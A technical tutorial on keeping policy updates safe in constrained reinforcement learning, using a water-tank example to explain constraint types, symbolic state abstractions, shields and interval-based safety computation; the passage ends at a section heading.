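# Safe policy updates in constrained reinforcement learning using symbolic state abstractions

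## What makes a policy update safe

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Constrained reinforcement learning adds limits on that behaviour, such as that a robot arm must not strike a person or a reservoir must not overflow. Learning changes the agent's behaviour repeatedly, and any one of those changes can make a previously compliant agent break the limits. Standard algorithms optimise performance on the task and, as Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, do not guarantee that the agent will satisfy its constraints, either during training or after deployment.

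Some researchers use symbolic states to keep policy updates safe. They sort the situations an agent can meet into a finite number of named groups, such as "the level is between 8 and 9 metres", use those groups to compute which behaviour is safe, and then accept, reject or restrict each update based on the result. They must first define "safe", and researchers use the word for several different things.

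### States, policies and updates

The usual model of the agent's situation is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on what happened earlier.

A policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. It is often a neural network, and a list of numbers, the parameters θ, fixes how it behaves. Running the policy from a start state produces an episode: state, action, next state, next action and so on. The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

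r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. Most episodes involve chance, so training aims to maximize the expected return J(θ), the average return over all the episodes the policy could produce.

A policy update is one change to θ. In the most common family of methods the training program runs the current policy for a while, estimates the gradient g (the direction in which J rises fastest), and takes a step of size η along it:

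θ_new = θ + η g

The estimate of g comes from the episodes. In its basic form, the update makes actions from high-return episodes more probable and actions from low-return episodes less probable. Safety affects the update only if it is included in the reward. Berducci and Grosu (2022) warn in *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* that even a slight change in the parameters can have unexpected consequences for performance.

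### A tank with one parameter

A water tank is a simple enough example to solve by hand, and real tanks are much like it. *The Pump Scheduling Problem* (2022) describes a network in which four on/off pumps feed two elevated tanks. The maximum level is 10 metres, and safe operation keeps at least 3 metres in reserve for emergencies.

The level x of the simplified tank may start anywhere between 0 and 10 metres. At each step, the agent either fills the tank by 1 metre or drains it by 1 metre. Each step also adds a disturbance between −0.3 and +0.3 metres to represent uneven demand. The tank overflows if x rises above 10 and runs dry if x falls below 0. The policy has a single parameter, a threshold θ. It fills the tank when x is below θ and drains it otherwise.

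This policy is safe exactly when θ is from 1.3 to 8.7. The tank can overflow only on a filling step. The agent fills only when the level is below θ, and one step raises the level by at most 1.3 metres, so the next level stays below θ + 1.3. This is within the tank if θ is at most 8.7. The agent drains only when the level is at or above θ, and one step lowers it by at most 1.3 metres, so the tank cannot run dry if θ is at least 1.3. Outside this range, the policy can fail. With θ = 8.8, for example, the agent fills a tank at 8.75 metres, and an unlucky disturbance can raise the level to 10.05, which overflows the tank. The same limits apply if the tank always starts at 5 metres, because a few steps with suitable disturbances can bring the level just below a threshold that is too high or just above one that is too low.

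Now suppose the operator prefers a full tank and sets the reward at each step equal to the water level. Whatever θ is, the water rises by about a metre when it is below the threshold and falls by about a metre when it is above. If the disturbance is as likely to be positive as negative, the long-run average level is θ, and so is the average reward per step. The gradient of the average reward with respect to θ is therefore 1 everywhere in the safe range. With a step size of 0.5, an agent that starts at θ = 8.0 moves to 8.5 and then to 9.0. Both updates raise the average reward by 0.5, but the second produces a policy that can overflow the tank. The gradient can't be used to detect this, because it is the same at 8.5 as at 5.

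Even with a penalty for overflowing, the best threshold is slightly above 8.7 and therefore unsafe. If the threshold θ is a small distance ε above 8.7, an overflow requires a level within ε of the threshold and, in the same step, a disturbance near its maximum. For a uniformly distributed disturbance, the probability of this is at most ε²/1.2 per step. (Filling and draining move the level by whole metres, so in the long run the disturbances spread its fractional part evenly, and the level lies in any strip of width ε at most a fraction ε of the time. Within the strip, the disturbance is large enough with an average probability of ε/1.2.) At θ = 8.71, this gives at most one overflow in 12,000 steps on average. A penalty of 100 per overflow then reduces the average reward by at most 0.0083 per step, while the higher level increases it by 0.01. A larger penalty moves the best threshold closer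 to 8.7 but never makes it equal to 8.7, because the gain shrinks with ε and the expected penalty shrinks with ε².

Trained networks can also lose their safety when they are updated. Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SafeAdapt*, trained agents to cross Frozen Lake, a small grid with holes in the ice, and then fine-tuned them with an ordinary gradient method on a second layout with the holes elsewhere. The agents did perfectly on the new layout, but on the old one the share of episodes without a fall dropped from 1.00 to 0.10, averaged over ten training runs. The updated policies still chose a safe action in 88% of the states where a wrong move was possible, so a few bad choices on the usual route were enough to cause the falls. The test was harsh because the second round of training contained nothing about the old holes, and in a second environment the same procedure left every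 episode on the old task safe. Still, the Frozen Lake result shows that an update can make a policy unsafe in most episodes of the old task while it earns high reward on the new one.

### What a constraint can require

The standard way to keep safety apart from reward is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). It adds to the MDP a cost c for each step and a limit d, and poses the problem as

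maximise J(θ) subject to C(θ) = E[ c₀ + γ c₁ + γ² c₂ + … ] ≤ d

where E stands for the average over episodes. In the tank, c would be 1 whenever the level is outside the range from 0 to 10 and 0 otherwise. Several costs with separate limits can stand side by side, as in the version that Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022) give in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, count seven common ways of writing the constraint and explain the popularity of this one by its form: the expected cost has the same structure as the expected return, so the same mathematics applies to both. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), a 2017 algorithm that keeps the estimated expected cost under a limit at each update, builds on it.

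An expected cost is an average, so policies that behave very differently can have the same expected cost. For example, if the limit is 0.01 overflowing steps per episode, without discounting, a policy that overflows for one step in every hundredth episode meets it. So does a policy that overflows for 100 steps in one episode out of every 10,000 and never in the others.

A stricter requirement is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every state in the episode is safe. This is a state-wise constraint that tolerates a small chance of failure. By Boole's inequality, the probability of at least one violation is at most the expected number of violations, so keeping the expected number (again undiscounted) at or below δ is enough to satisfy the constraint. But a policy can satisfy the constraint without meeting that bound. For example, a policy that overflows 100 times in one episode out of a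 hundred, and never in the others, has a violation probability of 0.01 but an expected count of 1. Wachi and colleagues therefore class the expected-count version as a conservative approximation, since it may exclude policies that the probabilistic constraint would admit.

The third kind requires the state to be safe for every start state, every time step and every disturbance that the model allows. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition for systems without disturbances, up to a fixed number of steps. Some requirements naturally take this form. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that may release a glass only over a stable surface. Releasing it anywhere else even once breaks the glass, so being safe on average is not enough.

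The tank at θ = 8.71 shows how the three differ. If an episode starts at a random level and lasts 100 steps, the expected number of overflows is at most 100/12,000, or about 0.008, and the probability of at least one overflow is no larger.

| Requirement | Limit | Verdict at θ = 8.71 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of violations per episode | at most 0.01 | met |
| Probability that the whole episode is safe | at least 0.99 | met |
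| Every state safe under every disturbance | no exceptions | broken |

Testing is a poor way to find failures this rare. König and colleagues examined six policies with near-perfect returns on CartPole, a standard exercise in which a moving cart balances a pole. Their verifier could not prove any of the six safe for 200 steps. For one policy, they also searched for real failures and found them from only 12 of 100 million sampled start states. An evaluation over 1,000 episodes would have had roughly one chance in 8,000 of including such a start. The average return was too coarse a measure to reveal these failures. A badly designed reward does not explain them, because the agent in CartPole earns a point for each step until it fails, so the reward already covers the safety constraint completely.

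Wachi and colleagues observe that stricter safety formulations usually reduce reward. In the tank, requiring worst-case safety rules out the thresholds that earn the most reward. Whether a threshold is safe also depends entirely on the model. If the true disturbance reaches 0.5 metres, the safe range shrinks to 1.5–8.5, and a threshold of 8.7, proved safe under the old assumption, can let the tank overflow. If the disturbance has no upper bound, as with a normal distribution, no threshold is safe in the worst case and only a probabilistic requirement makes sense.

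A state-wise constraint still applies to whole episodes, so checking decisions one at a time may not show that a policy satisfies it. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, point out that a policy can be robust at each step and still violate safety as small errors build up over a long run. Momentum is another reason to look ahead. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, describe a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before it reaches the edge. The tank is unusually easy in this respect because at least one of the two actions is safe from every legal level.

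### During training or only afterwards

Training produces a sequence of policies, one after each update. Zhao and colleagues divide methods by which of these policies must satisfy the constraint. Safety after convergence requires only the final policy to satisfy it, so earlier policies may violate it, while safety during training requires every policy to satisfy it.

If the agent learns in a simulator, where an overflowing tank does no damage, an engineer only needs to check that the final policy is safe. On real equipment, every intermediate policy has to be safe too, because each one controls real water. The same applies to an agent that keeps learning after deployment, since each update goes straight into service.

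To discover better behaviour, a learning agent often explores actions other than the one its policy rates highest, so a safety guarantee for the training period has to cover the actions it actually takes. Anisimov and colleagues call a policy safe if its top-rated action is safe in every state where a wrong move is possible, and they state that this definition covers deployment without random choices. A tank agent with θ = 8 is safe by that definition, but if it fills at random in one step out of twenty, it will eventually fill at 9.5 metres.

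### Two meanings of a safe update

A separate body of work goes by the name "safe policy improvement", and its guarantee concerns something else. The setting is offline: an old policy has left behind a record of its actions and their results, and the task is to compute a better policy from that record without trying anything out. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, state the goal as

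Pr( J(new) ≥ J(old) − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ

A policy update is safe if, with high probability, the return falls by no more than a small amount ζ. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) describes a well-known algorithm that meets this condition by departing from the old policy only where there is sufficient recorded data.

This protects the owner of a working system from a change for the worse, but it does not ensure that the new policy satisfies the constraint. Galesloot and colleagues state that the method assumes the old policy was safe and does not guarantee that the new one is. In the tank, the move from θ = 8.5 to 9.0 raises the return and passes the test even with ζ = 0, yet it makes overflow possible, whereas the move back to 8.5 restores safety but fails the test for any ζ below half a metre. Berducci and Grosu partly address this by applying the same kind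 of statistical test to safety costs as well as to reward. This gives a high-confidence limit on expected violations, which is weaker than a worst-case guarantee.

A policy update is safe if the updated policy still satisfies the constraint. The size of the step does not determine whether the update is safe. Moving θ from 8.69 to 8.71 violates the tank's worst-case constraint, while moving it from 2 to 8 does not.

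### The order of work

The tank problem has an exact formula for its answer because one number describes the state and another describes the policy. There is no such formula for a neural network that reads a dozen sensors, and the work is then done in stages.

1. State the constraint: which states are unsafe, which of the three kinds of requirement applies, whether it covers training, and what the model assumes about disturbances.
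2. Build the symbolic states. Imperial College London's *An Abstraction-based Technique for Safe Reinforcement Learning (EPSRC NIA Project)* gives the aim as a smaller state space that preserves all the safety-related features of the original. For the tank, ten boxes of one metre each would be a first attempt.
3. Compute safety on the symbolic states: from which boxes, and under which actions, the level is certain to stay within the tank.
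4. Control the update. The training program can check each candidate policy and reject the unsafe ones, move a candidate to the nearest policy that passes, or confine θ in advance to a region such as 1.3 to 8.7.
5. Decide what must stay in place at run time. A policy with a complete proof can run alone for as long as the model holds. Where the proof has gaps, or the agent still explores, a shield, a component that replaces or forbids unsafe actions while the agent runs, has to remain.

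## Dividing continuous states into symbolic states

The water level can be any real number from 0 to 10, so a program cannot check every level individually. It can instead check a few groups of levels, as long as each conclusion about a group holds for every level in it. The engineer's choice of boundaries between groups largely determines how much the program can prove and how long it takes.

### The abstraction map

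An abstraction map α assigns every concrete state s to exactly one symbolic state α(s). Behind each symbolic state z stands a set of concrete states:

[z] = { s : α(s) = z }

These sets do not overlap, and together they cover the whole state space. Each one is a cell. Five cells of 2 metres divide the legal levels of the tank:

| Symbolic state | Levels behind it, in metres |
|---|---|
| very low | 0 ≤ x < 2 |
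| low | 2 ≤ x < 4 |
| middle | 4 ≤ x < 6 |
| high | 6 ≤ x < 8 |
| very high | 8 ≤ x ≤ 10 |

Two more symbols, "dry" for x < 0 and "overflow" for x > 10, cover the unsafe levels. A level of 8.7 metres maps to "very high", and [very high] is the set of all levels from 8 to 10.

No symbolic state may contain both safe and unsafe concrete states, because any label on it would be wrong for some of its members. More generally, *An Iterative Abstraction Algorithm for Reactive Correct-by-Construction Controller Synthesis* (2015) calls a division "proposition preserving" if every basic statement in the specification has the same truth value throughout each cell. The tank's division satisfies this because cell edges fall exactly at 0 and 10 metres. If the same 2-metre cells started at −1, the top one would run from 9 to 11 metres and include levels both below and above the tank's rim.

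Cell edges can't always follow the boundary between safe and unsafe states; rectangular cells, for example, never fit a round obstacle exactly. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) counts a cell as safe only if all of it lies inside the safe set. This labels some safe states near the boundary as unsafe, but never labels an unsafe state as safe.

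A cell that passes this test contains no unsafe states, but the system may still move from it into an unsafe state. For example, filling the tank from 9 metres, a level in the "very high" cell, can make it overflow. The program therefore still has to compute the transitions between cells.

### Where to draw the boundaries

An engineer who knows the system can write the relevant predicates by hand. In predicate abstraction, as defined in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, 2023), a symbolic state is a list of truth values, one for each predicate, so n predicates give at most 2ⁿ symbolic states. The four predicates "the level is at least 2", "at least 4", "at least 6" and "at least 8" produce the tank's five cells. Only five of the sixteen combinations of truth values can occur because, for example, a level of at least 6 is also at least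 2. Predicates can also compare variables, as in "tank A is no fuller than tank B", which a grid can only approximate with many small cells.

Choosing the predicates is hard. Vinzent and colleagues describe earlier experiments with hand-made sets in which the method worked well only at a "sweetspot" between too few predicates and too many. When there are few predicates, each symbol covers a large region and working out what a neural network does across it takes a lot of computation, but the number of symbols grows exponentially as predicates are added. Their program therefore starts with no predicates and adds them where a proof attempt fails. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) extends the method to requirements that limit the probability of failure.

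A regular grid requires much less insight from the engineer, who picks a cell width w and a starting point o for each variable. The cell number of a value x is (x − o)/w, rounded down. For the tank, w is 2 and o is 0. Finding the cell takes one division per variable. The grid does not depend on the policy, so a training program can compute once which actions are safe in each cell and reuse the result after every update.

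Another option is to divide the state space where the policy changes its action. This is easy if the policy is a decision tree that compares one variable at a time with a number, because each leaf then corresponds to a box with a single action. König and colleagues use these boxes in their verifier. At θ = 8.5, the tank policy has two boxes, filling from 0 to 8.5 metres and draining from 8.5 to 10. Filling from the lower box reaches at most 9.8 metres and draining from the upper one reaches at least 7.2, so two boxes are enough to prove the policy safe. On the five-cell grid, the threshold falls inside the "very high" cell. A program that records only that the policy sometimes fills in that cell has to allow for filling at 9.9 metres, so it rejects a safe policy.

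The drawback is that the boxes are specific to one policy. An update moves the threshold, so the program has to divide the states into boxes and check them again. König and colleagues also note that larger trees split the reachable states into more pieces.

A program can search for boxes that a neural network does not list explicitly. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a method that computes upper and lower bounds, over a region of states, on a network output whose sign shows whether the policy picks a given action. If both bounds have the same sign, the policy either always or never picks that action in the region. Otherwise the program splits the region and repeats the calculation on each piece, until the piece's bounds have the same sign or it reaches a chosen minimum size.

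### How the number of cells grows

A grid with k cells per variable has kᵈ cells for d variables. With 100 cells per variable, two variables need 10,000 cells and three need a million. The cart-pole system has only four variables (the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and angular velocity), but its grid would need 100 million cells. Halving the cell width in all four directions would multiply that count by 16.

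Even two continuous variables can require many cells if the boundary between safe and unsafe actions is intricate. *Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that computes shields on grids. In one example, a player must keep a ball bouncing by hitting it from above. The grid has 1,300 intervals for the ball's velocity, 550 for its height, and two values for whether it is in the air or stopped, which gives 1,430,000 cells. A coarser grid allows fewer actions or none.

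Many neighbouring cells allow the same actions, so the tool can merge them into 2,972 larger regions. Merging saves memory on the device that will use the result, but it doesn't reduce the initial computation, because the tool has to process all the small cells before it can determine which ones to merge. Learning the model from data doesn't remove the problem either. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) reports the same explosion in the number of cells for its grid and suggests dividing the system into smaller subsystems.

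### Keeping only the variables that matter

The most effective way to shrink a grid is to remove a whole variable. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) keep only the features relevant to the safety requirement. Users of their software supply a translation function that removes the other features from the agent's observations and, where necessary, rounds continuous values to the cells of the abstract model. Pranger and Könighofer warn that building such a model can take considerable effort.

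A symbolic abstraction of a spacecraft can discard most of the variables used to simulate it. According to *Shielded Deep Reinforcement Learning for Complex Spacecraft Tasking* (Reed, Schaub and Lahijanian, 2024), an accurate simulation can need thousands of variables, but the paper's example of a safety rule involves only two quantities. Each has a limit that becomes a predicate: the stored charge must not fall below 20%, and the reaction wheels, which turn the craft, must not exceed 80% of their maximum speed.

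The abstraction needs the variables that appear in the rule and any others that influence how those will change. In their 2024 transformation paper, Brorholt and colleagues require only that the pole stay nearly upright. They can drop the cart's position and speed because, in the equations of motion, the pole's acceleration depends only on its angle, its angular velocity and the applied force. With 30 intervals per variable, the grid then has 900 cells instead of 810,000. In König and colleagues' version of the task, the agent also fails if the cart leaves its track, so the abstraction must keep the cart's position and speed.

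A variable omitted from the state can either be allowed to take any of its values or be fixed at one of them. Suppose that the disturbance in the tank is between −0.3 and 0 at midday, when demand is high, and between 0 and +0.3 at night. An engineer who leaves the time of day out of the state can allow the full range from −0.3 to +0.3 at every step, which is sound but somewhat cautious. If the engineer instead fixes the time at midday, filling from 8.9 metres appears safe because the level reaches at most 9.9, but at night it can reach 10.2. Uppaal Coshy fixes each omitted variable at its initial value, and Brorholt and colleagues warn that a careless omission can make the shield unsound. Their rule of thumb is to omit a variable only if it has the same value whenever the agent acts, or if it merely records performance, such as a running cost.

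Dropping variables can also make a solvable problem look impossible. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) studies a line of ten cars, each of which must keep its distance from the one in front. The full system has ten speeds and nine distances, but each controlled car uses only three variables: its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them. For most of the cars, no safe shield exists on those three variables, because the car behind might crash into them. Adding the distance to the car behind doesn't help, since the car in front cannot control it. The paper instead computes each shield under the assumption that the car behind will not crash, which that car's own shield guarantees. This reduced the computation time from hours to seconds.

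### An abstract model written by hand

In *Assured Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Abstract Policies*, Mason, Calinescu and colleagues (2017) wrote an abstract decision process by hand, with its own states and actions. In their first task, an agent collects flags in a building and then heads for a goal area. Cameras monitor four of the doorways, and the mission ends if they detect the agent.

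The full problem has 14,976 states. The abstract model has 448, because it treats each room or hallway as a single place and defines a symbolic state as a place and the flags collected so far. Its actions are moves from one place to the next. Mason and colleagues wrote the constraints in probabilistic computation tree logic, a formal language for statements about the probability and expected cost of future events. The agent had to reach the goal with a probability of at least 0.75 and collect more than two flags on average.

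An abstract policy picks one exit for every symbolic state, and there are about 4 × 10⁹⁹ such policies. The researchers drew 10,000 at random and checked them with PRISM, a program that calculates these probabilities from a model. Only 14 met both constraints. They chose three of these and let the agent learn in the full building, with actions that conflicted with the abstract policy removed. For instance, if an abstract policy never enters room A, an agent at the door of room A cannot step inside. The agent was free to look for flags within the permitted rooms and for the safest way through each doorway.

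| Learning | Probability of reaching the goal | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 0.72 | 4.01 |
| Abstract policy A | 0.90 | 2.85 |
| Abstract policy B | 0.81 | 3.62 |
| Abstract policy C | 0.78 | 4.50 |

With policy C, the agent did better on both measures than the unrestricted agent, which also missed the required 0.75. The restricted agent trained for 100,000 episodes, and the unrestricted agent for 20 million. The abstract policy had already set the route, so the restricted agent had much less to explore.

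The second task was a simulated assistant that helps a person with dementia to wash their hands. It gives spoken prompts and calls a caregiver after too many mistakes. The probability of a call per wash had to be at least 5%, so that the person regularly saw the caregiver, and at most 20%, so that the caregiver was not overworked. This time 786 of 10,000 random abstract policies met the constraint. The three that the researchers used led to call probabilities of 8%, 13% and 18% after learning. The unrestricted agent called the caregiver in only 0.04% of washes, and its prompts caused far more distress, scoring 8.31 on the researchers' measure against 1.38 to 2.17 for the restricted agents. In this task the restrictions slowed learning, because the agent could try out different voices only when the abstract policy permitted a prompt.

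The abstract flag-collection model can understate the risk of detection while the agent is still learning. A camera is most likely to detect the agent in the middle of its view and least likely at the edge. At one doorway, the probabilities are 0.18 and 0.06. The model has only one probability per doorway, and Mason and colleagues used the lowest because they assumed the agent would learn to cross there. Until it does, it will sometimes cross in full view, which at this doorway carries three times the assumed risk. They acknowledge that the requirements may not be met if learning stops before it reaches an optimal policy. In the previous section's terms, the method offers safety after convergence but not during training.

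The approach also depends on the hand-written model being right. Riley, Calinescu and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Quantitative Verification for Assured Multi-Agent Policies*, applied the approach to two robots that patrol six rooms of a nuclear plant, and they caution that the guarantees may not hold if the abstract model leaves out something important. Mason (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Formally Verified Abstract Policies*, added a way to revise the model when the initial knowledge proves wrong or incomplete. In the patrol task, each room needed three visits, so the symbolic states had to include visit counts as well as locations. With four possible counts per room, even this small task allows 6² × 4⁶ = 147,456 combinations.

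### Changing coordinates before laying the grid

A grid works badly when the system moves diagonally across its cells. In their transformation paper, Brorholt and colleagues illustrate this with a point that moves in a circle around the origin, where there is a round obstacle. Any point that starts outside the obstacle stays safe forever. But on a square grid, some points in the cells near the obstacle move into cells that touch it, so the program has to mark those nearby cells as unsafe too. The same then happens to their neighbours, and on a coarse grid this continues until no safe cell is left.

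If angle and radius replace the two original coordinates, the problem disappears. The radius never changes, so each cell leads only to cells at the same radius. The researchers tested the idea on three systems:

| System | New coordinates | Cells | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite avoiding obstacles | angle and radius | 176,400 → 27,300 | 2 min 41 s → 10 s |
| Bouncing ball | energy and velocity | 520,000 → 650 | 19 min → 1.3 s |
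| Cart-pole | angle and adjusted angular velocity | 900 → 400 | 0.51 s → 0.24 s |

The ball gained most because its mechanical energy stays constant in flight. For a ball of mass 1 at height p and velocity v, the energy is

E = 9.81 p + v²/2

Dividing states by energy alone is not enough, because the player can hit the ball only at a height of 4 metres or more. Energy and velocity together determine the height. If states are instead divided by energy and height, a rising ball and a falling ball share a symbol, because energy and height give v² but not the sign of v. Every cell is then classified as unsafe.

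For the cart-pole, the researchers knew of no useful constant, so they ran the safety computation for only three steps on a coarse grid to find the rough shape of the boundary between the permitted actions. They fitted a curve to that shape and replaced the angular velocity with its distance from the curve. This roughly halved the number of cells, compared with an 800-fold reduction for the ball. These ratios are approximate because the researchers matched the precision of the grids by eye, but the reduction for the ball is too large to be explained by imprecise matching. A later test in Uppaal Coshy found a similar reduction for the ball, from 1,430,000 cells to 1,300.

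### How a bad division shows itself

If the cells are too coarse, the computation may find no safe action anywhere. Suppose the whole tank, from 0 to 10 metres, is a single symbolic state. Filling could overflow it from 9.5 metres and draining could empty it from 0.5 metres, so neither action is safe for the whole cell. Splitting the tank into two cells solves this, because the agent can fill in the lower half and drain in the upper half. Similarly, the cart-pole has no safe cells on a 20 × 20 grid in the original coordinates but has a usable set at 30 × 30. This failure wastes time but is easy to notice, because the program returns an empty result.

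An unsafe state inside a cell with a safe label gives no such warning. It can arise when a program tests sample points instead of whole cells. Uppaal Coshy does this, and labels a cell safe if every sampled point in it is safe. With one sample per cell, it tests only the lower corner, so a tank cell from 9 to 11 metres would pass even though half of it lies above the rim. More samples would catch this case but could still miss a small unsafe pocket between them. Sampling is exact when the unsafe condition is a separate discrete mode, such as "the ball has stopped", because all the points in a cell then have the same status.

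Brorholt and colleagues used three or four samples per variable, then simulated each shield 10,000 times without a failure. With 99% confidence, this puts the probability of an unsafe run below about 0.5%. That bound can satisfy a probabilistic requirement, but a worst-case requirement needs a proof that each cell lies entirely within the safe region. For the tank, this only means comparing the cell's two edges with 0 and 10.

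## Computing which symbolic states and actions are safe

A program finds the safe actions in each cell by computing which cells the system could enter next under each action, then removing the actions that could lead to an unsafe cell.

### Pushing a cell through the dynamics

Interval arithmetic applies ordinary operations to whole ranges of numbers. To add two intervals, the program adds their lower ends and their upper ends:

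[a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]

In the tank's "very high" cell, the level is in [8, 10]. Filling adds 1 metre and a disturbance between −0.3 and 0.3, so the next level is in

[8, 10] + 1 + [−0.3, 0.3] = [8.7, 11.3]

This range overlaps the cells "very high" and "overflow", and the program records both as possible successors. The same sums for all five cells give:

| Symbolic state | Next level after filling | Next level after draining | Actions that cannot leave the tank's limits |
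|---|---|---|---|
| very low (0–2) | 0.7 to 3.3 | −1.3 to 1.3 | fill |
| low (2–4) | 2.7 to 5.3 | 0.7 to 3.3 | fill, drain |
| middle (4–6) | 4.7 to 7.3 | 2.7 to 5.3 | fill, drain |
| high (6–8) | 6.7 to 9.3 | 4.7 to 7.3 | fill, drain |
| very high (8–10) | 8.7 to 11.3 | 6.7 to 9.3 | drain |

This is a small case of abstract interpretation, a method for reasoning about all possible runs of a system at once. Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri (2023) state its central requirement in *Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation*. If f gives the next state for a single state, the program needs a version f# that takes a set of states and returns a set containing f(s) for every s in the original set. The result is an over-approximation, since it may also contain states that the system never reaches.

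In their worked example, an agent starts at position 1 and moves by whatever position its sensor reports. The sensor can be wrong by up to 0.5 in either direction. With three choices of sensor error, the expected reward over two steps is 6, 5.9 and 5.1. Interval arithmetic covers all possible errors together and puts the expected reward between 4 and 8. An error of −0.5 at both steps gives an expected reward of 4, which is lower than the worst case of 5.1 suggested by the three runs.

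For the tank, it's enough to compute the next level from each end of a cell, because a higher current level always gives a higher next level. This shortcut fails for functions such as squaring, which maps both ends of [−1, 1] to 1 but the middle to 0, so an interval program needs a separate rule for squares.

### Deleting pairs until nothing changes

The program now has a list of state-action pairs, such as "very high, fill", and the possible successors of each. It proceeds as follows.

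1. Mark the unsafe symbols, here "dry" and "overflow".
2. Delete every pair that has a marked symbol among its possible successors.
3. Mark every symbol that has no actions left.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a pass changes nothing.

The procedure always stops because there are finitely many pairs and it never restores a deleted pair. The result is a fixed point, meaning another pass would return the same set. In the tank, the first pass deletes "very high, fill" and "very low, drain". Every cell still has an action, so the second pass changes nothing and eight of the ten pairs remain.

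Other systems need more than one pass. Suppose the drain valve jams whenever the level is 8 metres or more, so that draining there changes the level only by the disturbance. Draining from "very high" then leaves the level between 7.7 and 10.3 metres and may overflow the tank. The first pass deletes both actions in that cell, and the program marks the cell. Filling from "high" can raise the level to 9.3 metres, which is inside the marked cell, so the second pass deletes that pair too. The third pass changes nothing. The agent now has to stop filling at 6 metres, well before any single step could overflow the tank.

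### Why the surviving pairs are safe

Let W be the set of symbols still unmarked at the end. Suppose the current level belongs to a symbol in W and the agent takes one of that symbol's remaining actions.

- Because the successors are an over-approximation, the symbol of the next level is among those the program recorded for this pair.
- All of those symbols are in W, since otherwise step 2 would have deleted the pair.
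- W contains no unsafe symbol, so the next level is safe. Its symbol also has at least one surviving action, because otherwise step 3 would have marked it.

The same argument then applies to the next step, and to every step after that. An agent that starts in W and takes only surviving actions therefore never reaches an unsafe state. It doesn't matter how the agent chooses among those actions, so the proof covers random exploration and remains valid after every policy update. (The list of pairs can also serve as a filter while the agent runs.)

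A deleted pair may still be safe at the tank's actual level. Filling from 8 metres reaches at most 9.3, but the program deletes filling for the whole cell because of levels like 9.9. The error also builds up over several steps, since the program tracks only which cell the level is in. Two filling steps from 4 metres reach at most 6.6. On the grid, however, the first step can lead from "middle" to "high" and the second from "high" to "very high", so the program has to allow for a level above 8.

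### Inductive invariants

An inductive invariant is a set of states that contains every start state and no unsafe state, and that the agent cannot leave while following its policy. If the agent starts in W and its policy uses only surviving pairs, W is an inductive invariant. Checking one step from every state in the set is enough to prove that the agent stays safe indefinitely.

A safe set may fail this check even if the agent never leaves it. With a start level of 5 metres and a threshold of 6, the level in the tank with the jamming valve never rises above 7.3 metres, so it always stays between 0 and 10. But the range from 0 to 10 is not an inductive invariant, because it includes 9.9 metres, from which a jammed drain can lead to an overflow. The range from 0 up to 8 metres, which the deletion procedure found when it removed the "very high" cell, passes the check.

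For a single policy, a program can also work forwards. It starts from the initial states, adds every state reachable in one step, then in two, and stops when a step adds nothing new. *Formal Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Bacci, 2021) uses this approach to verify neural-network policies over unbounded time. The program skips states that the policy never visits, but it has to start again if an update changes which states those are.

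### Cell width and false alarms

A threshold policy passes the grid check if it uses only surviving pairs. It must not fill at any level in a cell where the program has deleted filling, and the same goes for draining. The exact safe range for the threshold is 1.3 to 8.7, and the grid certifies part or all of it:

| Cell width | Number of cells | Certified thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 1 | none |
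| 5 m | 2 | 5 only |
| 2 m | 5 | 2 to 8 |
| 1 m | 10 | 2 to 8 |
| 0.5 m | 20 | 1.5 to 8.5 |
| 0.1 m | 100 | 1.3 to 8.7 |

Halving the cell width from 2 metres to 1 metre does not enlarge the certified range. The upper limit is the highest cell edge at or below 8.7 metres, which is 8 metres on both grids. The range depends on where the edges fall, so three cells with edges at 1.3 and 8.7 metres give the same range as a hundred equal cells.

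Counterexample-guided refinement looks for such edges automatically. Suppose the program checks a threshold of 8.5 metres on the 2-metre grid. It finds a possible violation because the policy sometimes fills the tank in the "very high" cell, where filling can cause an overflow. It then checks whether any real level produces this violation. The policy fills only when the level is below 8.5 metres, and filling from there raises it to at most 9.8 metres, so the counterexample is spurious. The program splits the cell at 8.5 metres, repeats the check and proves the policy safe with six cells.

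With a threshold of 8.8, the same search finds a real counterexample, such as filling at 8.75 metres with a disturbance of 0.3. Further splitting cannot remove it, so the program rejects the policy. A training program can also use real counterexamples to retrain the policy.

Marzari and colleagues note that refinement by repeatedly splitting a neural network's input region can take an exponential number of checks in the worst case. They also report that over-approximation gets worse as the time horizon grows, so longer predictions need more splitting.

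### Boxes, zonotopes and polyhedra

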